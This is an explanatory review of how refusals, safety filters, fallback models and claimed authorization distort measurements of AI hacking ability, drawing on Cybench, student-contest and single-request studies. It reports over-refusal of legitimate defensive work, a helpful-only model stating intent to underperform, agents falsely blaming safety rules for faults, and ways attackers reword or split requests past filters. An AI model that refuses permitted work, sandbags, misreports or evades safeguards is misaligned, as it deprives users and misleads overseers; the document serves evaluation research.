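# Refusals and claimed authorization in measurements of AI hacking ability

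## How a refusal enters a hacking score

Large language models can find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them and work their way through a computer network with little human help. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test these abilities, and the results inform decisions about who may use a model and under what restrictions. Most models learn in training to decline harmful requests, and some developers add filters that cut a conversation off. A test run that ends in either way yields no solution, and the usual scoring rule counts it as a failure. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of skill or only the effect of these safeguards. Models often comply more readily when the prompt describes the work as a competition exercise or an approved penetration test (an attack that a system's owner has ordered to find weak points). Two laboratories that word their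 prompts differently can therefore give one model the same tasks and report different abilities.

### The parts of a test

Cybench is a widely used test made up of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are exercises from hacking competitions. The solver must find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested sixteen models on Cybench's 39 tasks. Each model worked as an agent, meaning that it issued commands and read the results in a loop until it submitted an answer or hit a limit. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt to the end. Nearly every model had three runs per task, or 117 in total. The software around the model, called the harness, presented the task, supplied a command line and Python, stopped most runs once they had cost $2.10, and logged what happened. The success check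 compared the submitted string with the flag and allowed three tries.

A check like this gives strong evidence of success when the flag turns up, but it doesn't show why an attempt failed. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), which compares ordinary models with versions altered to refuse less, lists several possible causes besides refusal: weak reasoning, tool failures, a task that was too hard, a limit on steps or time, and a missing submission. A refusal gets the same score of zero as any of these.

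Kassianik and colleagues' harness flagged a refusal and ended the run when a turn contained an apology or policy phrase and no command, or when the provider's own filter stopped the turn. They still counted the refused runs as failures in the total. Claude Fable 5, a general-release model from the developer Anthropic, stopped in all 117 runs before issuing any command, so it scored 0%. The researchers attribute that score to a policy filter, not to a lack of ability.

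A reasonable argument for the rule is that a buyer who wants a penetration test gets nothing from a tool that declines to run one. Kassianik and colleagues treated six connection and software errors of another model, MiniMax M3, the same way, because the score describes the deployed system, including its faults. But the rule can produce odd results. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, a provider's filter ended one of 361 tasks because the screen showed a plaintext password and some text about a jail-escape test. The harness resent the same content, hit the filter again and stopped, and the task counted as a failure by the agent. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, by default marks a refusal as a failure even in two groups of tasks where refusing is the right answer, so its release includes a second set of scores that credits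 those refusals.

Other researchers take refusals out of the score. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests penetration testing stage by stage, reruns a refused task and does not count the refusal against the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), from the related field of biological risk, drops refused runs from the total before computing the pass rate. The same model behaviour can therefore get three different scores, depending on a rule seldom stated alongside the headline figure.

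### Why the text of a request settles so little

Safeguards cannot stop only attackers, because defenders do much of their work with the same techniques. For example, a defender checking whether a flaw is dangerous writes an exploit for it, just as an attacker would. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) points out that security work often reads like an attack even when it is local, authorized and done on a deliberately vulnerable system. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) note in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that agents cannot reliably verify authorization, and that a user could easily forge any document the agent asked for.

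The AI security company Irregular has proposed a way of deciding that ignores the story altogether. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, start from a pair of requests for identical actions: search a company's cloud storage for files that look like credentials, copy them, then clear the access logs. Three leading models refused one version and carried out the other. Only the preamble differed. The framework asks experts to disregard the stated purpose and rate the technical substance on five scales:

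- Offensive action contribution is the share of a complete attack that the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk is the harm that could follow if the user meant harm, given how far it could spread, how reversible it is and how likely someone is to notice.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise in the response, from that of a layperson to that of a specialist with ten or more years of experience.
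- Defensive benefit is how much the response could improve the user's own security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often such a request comes up in ordinary, honest work.

The contribution scale rates how much complying with a request would add to an attack. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors adds nothing, and checking it for common web vulnerabilities adds a little. Also writing an exploit for each flaw makes the contribution "meaningful", and then finding exposed targets and running the exploits against them brings it to the top of the scale. The cloud-storage request has the same expert ratings whatever its preamble says: meaningful contribution, medium risk, low to moderate complexity, limited defensive benefit and low legitimate frequency.

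A developer still has to decide which requests to allow. One sample policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter account of the framework, acknowledges that such a strict policy would probably block many useful defensive requests. The alternatives to a plain refusal in Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* include allowing a request once the user has passed some verification, and refusing it while monitoring the account.

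Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has gaps. Experts assign the ratings by hand and sometimes disagree. The framework is also applied to one prompt at a time, so an attacker can split an operation into pieces that each look harmless. But it does explain why hacking tests run into refusals so often. A test of exploit-writing consists almost entirely of requests near the top of the contribution scale, where nearly any policy will be at its strictest.

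### What can stop a run

Trained refusal is the model's own decision, learned in training, to decline all or part of a request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a documentation page for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, gives stealing credentials as an example of what the model learns to refuse. An agent can also refuse late in a task, for example by mapping a system and then declining to write the exploit.

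A classifier is a filter, separate from the main model, that screens the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe of Fable 5's internal activations screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. A classifier can stop a run that the main model would have continued.

Fallback hands a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. OpenAI sent suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to the older GPT-5.2, and Fable 5 hands flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting score can't simply be attributed to either model. It also depends on whether fallback is on, even when the filter is the same. Anthropic found that with fallback on, Fable 5 does about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. In a mode that blocks flagged requests without handing them over, Fable 5 made no progress on the tests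 that Anthropic published at the model's launch.

Which of these safeguards apply depends on the account's level of access. Under Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, ordinary accounts and those in the lower approved tier, Blue, get standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Only accounts in the higher tier, Red, get reduced refusals on that model. Approval takes effect only if Daybreak is also switched on for the request. If it is off, a tester with an approved account is measuring the model the public gets, perhaps without knowing it.

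Researchers test models with different combinations of these safeguards in place, and the terms for the resulting versions are worth fixing now.

| Version | Trained refusal | Classifiers and fallback | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Active | Active | The public |
| Restricted-access | Usually active | Partly lifted | Vetted users |
| Classifiers-off | May remain | Off | Testers |
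| Helpful-only | Not trained in, or trained away | Off when the aim is to measure ability | The developer's own testers |

Developers can sell two of these versions under different names, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and its restricted-access counterpart, Mythos 5. A restricted-access version can still block some requests. When OpenAI opened GPT-5.5 to vetted defenders, it reduced refusals from classifiers but continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of third parties' systems.

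Testing a model with its classifiers off is easily confused with testing a helpful-only variant. Switching off an external filter does not change the model's training, so any tendency to refuse remains. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with safeguards off, but used a helpful-only variant for some of its biology tests because the ordinary model was prone to refusing them. The cyber results are therefore classifiers-off results, and they reflect the model's full ability only to the extent that it did not hold back.

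In a sample of 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic found six in which the helpful-only variant still considered refusing before going ahead, and two in which its reasoning stated an intention not to try too hard at one part of a biological task. Anthropic thinks a significant effect on its results is unlikely. When ordinary training blocks a measurement completely, a helpful-only version may be the only way to get one. On a test of running influence campaigns, the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused, but Anthropic could establish that the helpful-only version fell well short of autonomous operation.

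### The arithmetic

A score that counts refusals as failures is the product of two quantities:

observed success = share of runs attempted × success among attempted runs

Jones and colleagues use a version of this to measure usefulness. They multiply a model's proficiency by one minus its refusal rate. They measure proficiency in a setting with an obvious local test server, and refusals in one where the same server appears under a real website's address. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time and scored 74%, while Gemini 3 Flash refused 70% of the time and scored 24%. Dividing each score by one minus the refusal rate gives a proficiency of roughly 80% or a little more for both models, so nearly all of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in refusal rates.

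Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 runs, refuses 30 and fails the other 30 after a real attempt. It attempted 70% of the runs and solved 57% of those, and 0.70 × 0.57 gives the observed 40%. A researcher who drops the refusals reports 57%. Neither figure measures what the agent could do if it never refused, because nobody knows how the 30 refused runs would have gone. Its score would be between 40%, if all of them would have failed, and 70%, if all would have succeeded. Without further evidence, researchers should report that range.

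Zabihi and Pelaseyed reason the same way about tasks they had to exclude because of a faulty test environment. When they allowed for either outcome in the two missing pairs of runs, the measured difference between two models went from −3.85 percentage points to a range of −6.25 to −1.25.

The range is correct only if the researcher identified the refusals correctly and the 30 failures were real attempts. If ten of those failures were actually unnoticed refusals, the upper end would rise to 80%. The 40 successes must also be genuine, with no flags remembered from a published solution, and removing the refusals must not change the other 70 runs. The range applies only to these tasks, tools and budget, and it does not account for chance variation or for how the model might perform with a better harness.

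Dropping refusals from the score assumes that the refused runs resemble the attempted ones. Suppose half of the 100 runs are on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and all 30 refusals are on hard tasks. The agent solves 38 of the 50 easy runs and 2 of the 20 hard runs it attempts, which again makes 40. Had it attempted the other 30 at the same one-in-ten rate, it would have solved three more, for a true ability of 43%. Dropping the refusals gives 40 of 70, or 57%, which is far too high. The score can also come out too low, if a filter reacts to alarming words in tasks that happen to be simple. In PentestEval, all six refusals came in the two stages that produce exploits, which had 648 runs, and none came while models were gathering or sorting weaknesses. So few refusals barely change a score, but they do not look like a random sample of the work.

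Results from three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family provide a partial check on the arithmetic. Kassianik and colleagues ran the models on Cybench in early July 2026 and again later that month, after OpenAI had verified their account. The middle columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Refused, of 117 | Refusals as failures | Refusals dropped | Range | After verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
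| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 9.4–100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 65.8–99.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 79.5–88.0% | 72.6% |

For Sol and Terra, the later score falls inside the range and below the score that excludes refusals, as expected if the refused runs were harder than average. Sol's score excluding refusals is based on only 11 runs. Luna's later score falls below its range, which fewer refusals cannot explain, so something else must have changed between the two dates, or chance played a part. Sol's score on a separate test of defensive investigation, where it had refused nothing, also dropped over the same weeks, from 91.4% to 78.8%. The paper calls the comparison observational and does not attribute the whole difference to verification, but a rise from 9.4% to 87.2% is hard to attribute to drift.

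### Small stopping rates in long tasks

Even a low refusal rate per request can end most long runs early. If an agent has a chance *s* of stopping at each step, the share of runs that get through *n* steps is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of stopping at each step, about 82% of runs get through 20 steps, but only about 37% get through 100.

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, independently of the others. In real runs the risk varies, because writing the exploit may trigger a safeguard that reading a file rarely would. A classifier that sees the whole conversation may also become more likely to flag it as evidence builds up. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in the code that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. A constant risk of about 4% per turn would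 give the same average. A test that ended after five turns would have missed most of those flags.

Compounding also helps explain why refusals are more common on hard tasks. Hard tasks take more steps, and each step is another chance for a refusal. An agent that is stuck and would have failed anyway keeps working until it runs out of budget or trips a filter. If it trips a filter, the run is counted as a refusal instead of a failure. Dropping refusals then removes some of the model's worst runs from the total.

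### When refusal is noise and when it is the answer

A confound is a factor that affects the measured result and also varies with the thing being compared. Refusal is a confound in measurements of ability because developers tend to put the tightest safeguards on their strongest models. Before verification, the GPT-5.6 models ranked Luna, Terra, Sol from highest score to lowest, with Luna, which refused least, ahead by a wide margin. After verification, the order was Sol, Terra, Luna. Anyone who had read the first scores as a ranking of skill would have had the order backwards and judged Sol, the most capable of the three, to be nearly harmless.

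Other questions are about the product, as when a government wants to know what a stranger with an ordinary account can get out of a model. Refusals then belong in the score, and correcting for them would remove part of what the government wants to measure. Fable 5's 0% on Cybench is a sound result for this purpose, because the public version completed none of the tasks when given them in plain words in July 2026. But the result covers only plain requests. A determined attacker would reword, retry, split the work up or look for a way past the filter, so the share of runs attempted, which the formula treats as a property of the model, would also depend on the attacker.

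## Run logs: telling refusals from other failures

To work out a range for a model's ability, a researcher has to know which failed runs were refusals. Researchers can check this by reading each run's log, which records every prompt, reply and command, and doing so can show that the main reported figure is wrong.

### A refusal rate that came from an outage

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models each attack the same kind of machine 100 times. The machine had three planted weaknesses: a web shop open to SQL injection (slipping database commands into a search request), a remote login with a guessable password, and a file server that anyone could access and that held a list of credentials. The prompt described the work as an authorized security assessment and listed the phases to follow. An agent had 25 steps, and full success meant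 exploiting all three services.

| Outcome of 100 runs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three services exploited | 61 | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| Cut short by server errors | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared finished too early | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Quit within three steps | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Ran out of steps | 0 | 7 | 23 | 3 |
| Refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

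An early draft of the paper reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. The figure was wrong because the harness recorded nearly every error from Anthropic's servers as a refusal. Erdem audited the logs and found that 91 of Claude's 1,135 calls were labeled refusals, and that all 91 had the same recorded reply, a message that the server was overloaded. The errors affected 42 runs. Three still succeeded, and the other 39 ended early because the harness did not resend the failed calls and stopped a run at any "refusal" from the third step on.

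The evidence for an outage is strong. The error messages arrived in about half a second, while Claude's ordinary replies took 2.2 to 5 seconds, so the servers had probably rejected the requests before they reached the model. In one run, Claude had already carried out four steps of the attack under the same prompt when the fifth call failed. Other developers reported the same error on the same days. An outage could also explain what the draft had called a "refusal trap", in which one supposed refusal followed another 88% of the time, because an overloaded server is likely to still be overloaded a few seconds later.

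Treating the 39 lost runs as unknown puts Claude's score anywhere from 61% to 100%. Gemini lost no runs, and its 85% falls inside that range, so the raw scores don't show which model was more reliable on this target.

There is a good argument for going further and dropping the lost runs, because server outages don't depend on how hard the task is, as refusals often do. All 58 of Claude's error-free runs succeeded, which makes a true success rate below about 95% unlikely. Dropping the lost runs could inflate the success rate, since a struggling agent makes more calls and so is more likely to hit an error, but 32 of the 39 lost runs averaged only about three steps, too short for this to matter much. Claude was therefore probably the most reliable of the four, although its raw score was 24 points below Gemini's. The comparison is imperfect because Erdem also mistakenly left Claude at a higher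 randomness setting than the others.

### How far the finding of no refusals reaches

After the correction, the study's main safety finding is that no model refused in 400 runs, though Erdem says only that no refusal continued after the harness repeated its claim that the work was authorized. The harness did this whenever a model refused in either of its first two steps, then let the run continue. It also sent a reminder of the required format whenever a reply contained no command, so a model that declined in ordinary prose would have received that reminder too.

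Every run used the authorization framing, so we can't tell from these runs whether it made any difference. Erdem had written two other prompt styles but did not use them in this study.

Two of the harness's rules could also have removed refusals from the data. The harness labelled a step "unknown" when the reply lacked the expected tag, as a refusal in prose might. It then deleted and repeated any run that consisted entirely of unknown steps, on the assumption that the connection had failed. A run in which the model declined in prose at every step would have been deleted too. There is no sign that this happened. Erdem searched the remaining Claude logs for phrases such as "I cannot" and found no refusals, but that search could not cover the deleted runs.

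All four models were also older or small by March 2026, so their compliance is weak evidence of how newer models with stricter safeguards would behave. Fable 5 refused all its Cybench runs less than four months later.

### Four ways to score a refused run

An evaluator who has identified the refusals can count them as failures, exclude them, retry them or report them separately. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the model solved 40, refused 30 and failed 30 after a real attempt.

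| Rule | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | To describe what one plain request gets |
| Exclude | 57% | If refused runs resemble the rest |
| Retry once | 40–52%, if retries do no better than first attempts | To describe what a persistent user gets |
| Report separately | 40% solved, 30% refused, 30% failed | When readers have different questions |

The result of retrying depends on why the model refused. If refusals are random, the 30 repeated runs should split in the same proportions as the first 100, into 12 successes, 9 refusals and 9 failures. That raises the score to 52%, and further retries move it towards 57%, the score with refusals excluded. If the model always refuses certain tasks, the score stays at 40%. Server errors provide no information about the model, so an evaluator should repeat those runs.

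Excluding refusals is risky when they occur mostly on the items that matter most. *BioFirewall* (2026) used models to screen genetic sequences for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 71 of 100 sequences standing in for toxins, but only 18 of 100 harmless ones. With refusals excluded, its detection rate covers only the 29 toxin stand-ins it assessed.

Reporting refusals separately from other failures can also show that a good score understates a model's ability. In the Cybench results of Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 110 of 117 runs (94%). The researchers list seven refusals and count a refusal only where the run failed, so by their labels GPT-5.5 solved every run it didn't refuse.

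### How earlier benchmarks counted refusals

When Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) first tried out prompts for their benchmark, *Cybench*, some models refused on ethical grounds. The researchers then told the agent that it was a cybersecurity expert taking part in a challenge. With that wording, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused, and their refusals counted as failures. In the main comparison, each model had one attempt at each of 40 tasks, so a single refusal could lower its score by 2.5 percentage points, the same as the gap between Claude 3 Opus (10%) and GPT-4o (12.5%).

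Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, tested five models on 200 tasks from a student competition. The models could use a tool to give up, and the researchers counted runs in which a model gave up or returned no answer as failures. Such runs made up 53% of Claude 3's failures. The researchers saw no refusals on ethical grounds, but none of their five failure categories was for refusals, so they would probably have classified any they missed as giving up.

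They also gave each model five attempts per task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule hides refusals that occur on only some attempts. Suppose a model that sometimes refuses succeeds in 40% of its runs and would succeed in 57% if it never refused, with the same rates on every task and independent attempts. Its chance of at least one success in five attempts is then 92% with refusals and almost 99% without, so the gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to about 6.

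*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports refusal rates on tasks built from 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The agent has to find, exploit or patch the flaws. OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, had refusal rates of 14.1% and 11.2% with the two models it ran on. One of those models, o3, had a rate of 0.37% in the researchers' own harness, less than a thirtieth of its rate in Codex CLI. The researchers attribute the difference to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the task.

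Codex CLI patched 90% of the flaws with either model, but exploited only 47.5% with one and 32.5% with the other. The paper describes these agents as more capable at defence, but refusals may explain part of the gap. An agent that refuses to write an exploit has no script to submit, so it fails the task even if it has the skill to complete it. Codex CLI's built-in tools for editing code may also contribute to the gap.

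Later benchmarks handle refusals in different ways. *PentestEval* reruns refused tasks, while Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures and report the number of refusals beside the score. They also use two definitions of a refusal. On Cybench they count a refusal only if the run failed, but on their test of defensive investigation they count one anywhere in the log, even if the agent later answers correctly. Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the points on the defensive test, with refusals in 5 of its 93 runs.

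### Near misses and false successes

Logs are useful even when no model refuses, because failed runs can differ greatly in how far the agent got. Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work* describes an audit of agents that attacked 54 deliberately vulnerable websites without seeing their source code. The models were Anthropic's, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and four open-weight ones. Koyalwar read all the failed runs in the final set, of which there were coincidentally also 54. The agent had failed to discover the weakness in only one of them. In 46, it had attacked the right flaw but could not finish. In one run, the agent worked out the whole attack but failed because of a badly encoded ampersand. In another, it found the right server name in a file and then sent requests to the wrong one 24 times in a row.

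The successes needed checking as well. Half of them did not follow the route the task's designer intended. In six tasks, the flag could be obtained without any exploitation, in one case by making an ordinary purchase. In a subset that Koyalwar checked for side channels, about a quarter of runs got the flag through one, such as a password left exposed in the test environment. All of these count as skill in a solve rate, so correcting only for refusals would raise the score without removing these errors.

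Koyalwar works for ProjectDiscovery, a security software company, and companies in that market stand to gain if buyers look beyond solve rates, as the article urges. Koyalwar also left the supporting data to a conference talk, so readers of the article can't check how the runs were classified. The specific examples are more persuasive than the percentages. Koyalwar does acknowledge an important limit, which is that two ways of separating agents that lacked the skill from agents that had it but failed to use it gave results that differed by a factor of about five.

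The audit provides little evidence about refusals because the models most likely to refuse are missing from it. Koyalwar could not test Fable or Mythos even after going through a verification process, so the comparison excludes whole models rather than single runs. Koyalwar could read only summaries of the remaining closed models' reasoning, which left out much of the detail needed to explain a failure.

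### Keyword detectors and model judges

Reading hundreds of logs by hand is slow, so researchers often automate the sorting. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) defines two common measures, the share of replies that open with a phrase from a fixed list and the share that a model trained to detect refusals labels as refusals. Matching opening phrases takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it misses refusals that come later in the reply or use unusual wording.

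A phrase list can also count other failures as refusals. The list that Kassianik and colleagues used includes expressions of inability, so an agent that honestly reports that it could not find the flag could be counted as having refused. Some of GPT-5.5's seven refusals may be failures of this kind. The researchers call their detector a heuristic.

Some refusals contain no text, so a phrase detector misses them. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.1 refused, it returned empty text and a code giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Empty replies can also have other causes. In the original Cybench tests, OpenAI's o1-preview often returned nothing because its output limit was too low. The stop code distinguishes these cases if the harness stores it and interprets it correctly; Erdem's 42% came from misreading such codes.

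Even a correctly recorded refusal may have little to do with hacking. In the same tests of Fable 5.1, prompts containing 40 harmless digits drew refusals labelled "cyber" 44% of the time when the digits had spaces between them, and never when they did not.

A language model judge can handle varied wording, but it needs enough of the log. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents refuse actions that a user has no permission to request, used Claude Opus 4.7 to check 500 refusals that the benchmark had scored as correct. The judge found that 71.8% cited the missing permission, 10.0% had an unrelated cause and 18.2% were ambiguous, so more than a quarter of the apparent successes did not clearly show what the benchmark was meant to measure. The judge received at most 250 characters of each refusal, which may account for some of the ambiguous cases.

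Another approach is to have the agent declare a refusal in a fixed format. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage agents do to the systems they work on, requires a line beginning with "REFUSAL:" and compares the system's state before and after the run. If the agent declares a refusal but has made unauthorized changes, the run counts as damage. If it runs out of budget without declaring a refusal, the run counts as a failure, not a refusal. This removes most of the guesswork about whether the agent's wording amounts to a refusal, although an external filter that cuts off a reply won't add the line. Telling an agent how to refuse may also make it refuse more often.

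An agent's stated reason for stopping could be false. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested whether agents given faulty tool results would blame a safety rule for the technical fault. Under neutral prompts, they did so in one of 396 valid runs. In 56.6% of those runs, they presented the faulty result as a genuine finding that there was no data. In a hacking test, the equivalent error would be to report a target as secure because the scanner failed. Both rates exclude another 84 runs, all by Llama models, that ended in errors.

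### What to publish with a score

Erdem recommends that logs separate what the model did from what the provider's servers did. A reader who wants to apply a different scoring rule needs these counts for each model and group of tasks:

- runs started, including any that the harness deleted or repeated
- runs solved, and how many of them used a shortcut
- refusals by the model, split into those before the first command and those after it
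- blocks by a provider's filter, and requests handed to a weaker model
- server, connection and tool errors
- runs in which the agent gave up or wrongly declared the task finished
- runs that reached a limit on steps, time or cost
- wrong answers after a full attempt

The counts should come with the exact prompt, any messages the harness sent automatically, the method for identifying refusals and the number of labels a person checked. Erdem also recommends at least 30 runs per model and target. Even with 30 runs, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 18 points either way. That is roughly the difference, in the example above, between counting refusals as failures and excluding them.

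## Studies of single security requests

In a simpler kind of study, researchers send a model a single request and record whether it helps, instead of having it work as an agent. The model has no step limit and no exploit to finish, and each test costs so little that researchers can run thousands. Surprisingly, one such study found that models refused more often when the user claimed to have permission.

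### Refusals in a student defence contest

The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional hackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale, an AI data and testing company, analysed 2,390 single-request conversations from the contest. All of the students' work was authorized, so the researchers count every refusal as a mistake.

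The three models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. The rates varied much more between kinds of prompt than between models. "Attack vocabulary" in the table means any of eleven listed words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The paper doesn't give group sizes, so those here are calculated from its percentages and the total.

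| Prompts | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 118 | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 2,272 | 11.2% |
| Mentioning authorization | about 120–150 | 21.8% |
| Not mentioning authorization | about 2,250 | 11.6% |
| Attack vocabulary and authorization | 10 | 50.0% |
| Attack vocabulary, no authorization | 108 | 28.7% |
| System hardening | unknown | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | unknown | 34.3% |
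| Vulnerability assessment | unknown | 22.7% |
| Incident response | unknown | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | unknown | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues call attack vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal and describe the prompts with and without it as semantically equivalent. But they sorted the prompts by whether a listed word appeared and did not match them by meaning. A student who writes "payload" may well be asking for something more dangerous than one who doesn't. Most of the refusals also didn't involve the listed words, since 255 of the 291 were responses to prompts that contained none of them.

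The researchers' prediction test supports the same conclusion. They trained classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack vocabulary or mentioned authorization scored 0.572. One given a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that models react more to a general resemblance to harmful content than to particular words. This explanation fits the data better than the paper's headline comparison of 30.5% with 11.2%.

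The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening is odd, because hardening means protecting a system from attack. The category may be very small. Seven refusals in 16 prompts would give the same percentage, though so would 32 in 73. Task category alone predicted refusals hardly better than chance, at 0.569, which also suggests that the categories with high refusal rates contain few prompts.

Some of the replies counted as refusals may not be refusals. The researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, then checked the method by having three people label 200 replies. The detector marked half of these as refusals and the people marked 35%, with agreement on 80% of replies, so 35 of the detector's 100 refusals were false alarms and it missed five real ones. Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper bounds, but that isn't certain. The detector flagged only 12.2% of the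 full set, so the 200 replies cannot be a typical sample of it. If the researchers drew half of them from flagged replies and half from the rest, the full set would contain about 100 false alarms and about 100 missed refusals, and the overall refusal rate would be about right.

The comparisons between groups could therefore be wrong even if the total is about right. The detector's phrases include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", and a helpful answer about malware might contain either. Such false alarms would raise the rate for malware analysis and for prompts with attack vocabulary, but would hardly affect log analysis.

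### Does claiming permission cause refusals?

Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher refusal rate among prompts that mention authorization. A justification may lead the model to treat the request as sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often invent such claims. Both are plausible, but researchers first have to show that the claim itself affects refusals.

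The most striking figure, a refusal rate of 50.0% against 28.7%, is the weakest evidence because it comes from five refusals in ten prompts. One different reply would have changed it by ten percentage points. If authorization made no difference, at least five of the 36 refusals would still fall among those ten prompts by chance about 15% of the time. It is also unclear from the paper whether all three models received the same prompts. If they did, the ten prompts could come from only three or four distinct requests.

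The broader comparison, 21.8% against 11.6%, uses many more prompts, and the researchers calculate that chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. Attack vocabulary doesn't explain the gap either. Among prompts with none of the eleven attack words, the models refused roughly 20% of those that mentioned authorization and 11% of those that didn't.

Differences in what people were asking for could explain this. People mention permission when a request sounds bad, but rarely when they only want to read a log file. A list of eleven words is too crude to identify the requests that sound bad. In one example from the paper, Llama refused a request for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for a competition try-out. This is plainly an attack tool, yet the request contains none of the eleven words.

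The authorization label is also loose. "Our network", "competition" and "defender" all count, and "defender" would match a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. The researchers made an exception so that "PowerShell" would not count as "shell", but they describe no similar exception for Defender. Some prompts in the group may therefore not claim permission at all.

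To test the effect of claiming authorization, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite refused prompts without the authorization wording, then sent them again. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of about ten prompts, or a little over a third of those refused. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary on Scale's website, Campbell (2026) presents this drop as evidence that claiming authorization makes refusal more likely.

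The test adds to the evidence from the correlation because the underlying task stays roughly the same. But the researchers rewrote only prompts that a model had already refused, so the refusal rate could only fall. A model can also respond differently to the same prompt on each attempt, so some refused prompts would probably have been answered on a second try without any rewriting. If each had a 63% chance of refusal on every attempt, resending them all unchanged would on average produce the whole drop. The paper doesn't report resending the refused prompts unchanged or rewriting prompts that the models had answered.

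The rewriting also changed more than the claim. In the password example, the version that Llama answered replaced slang with standard prose but kept the reassuring context, describing the purpose as a cybersecurity challenge in slightly different words.

A better test would send every prompt both with and without the claim, whatever the first answer was. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) did this for legal work in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and illegal activity. They sent each prompt both unchanged and with an opening line in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel to a supreme court. They set the models' randomness to zero, so chance variation between attempts should explain little of any difference.

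In English, both claims significantly raised refusals in three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused. Gemma 4 and Apertus refused more often after a polite claim of legal authority than after an open instruction to ignore content restrictions. The researchers also tested 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss court judgments. On these, the supreme-court line raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Gemma 4 refused almost nothing with or without the line.

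A claim of authority can cause refusals by itself, at least in some small models. The effect varies so much between models and languages that it is a poor guide to how a leading model would respond to a hacking task. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested current models as agents and found that added context had no consistent effect. It changed little for three of five models, made one less helpful with safe requests, and made another refuse fewer risky ones. The evidence on the 2024 models in the student contest shows only that mentioning authorization did not reliably help and may have hurt, which is a narrower conclusion than the contest paper's.

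### Requests an attacker might make

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 tasks from an attacker's perspective, each in two forms: a short statement of a malicious aim and a detailed request in neutral terms. In one pair, the short form is a request for help with code for HTML smuggling, a technique for hiding a malicious file inside a web page. The neutral form is only a question about why the same code isn't saving its output.

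The study ran each set five times on three models that are now about two years old, alongside prompts from two earlier tests, HarmBench and CyberSecEval 2.

| Share of requests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied: HarmBench cybercrime prompts | 8% | 13% | 34% |
| Complied: CyberSecEval 2 attack prompts | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Complied: malicious aim stated | 64% | 68% | 81% |
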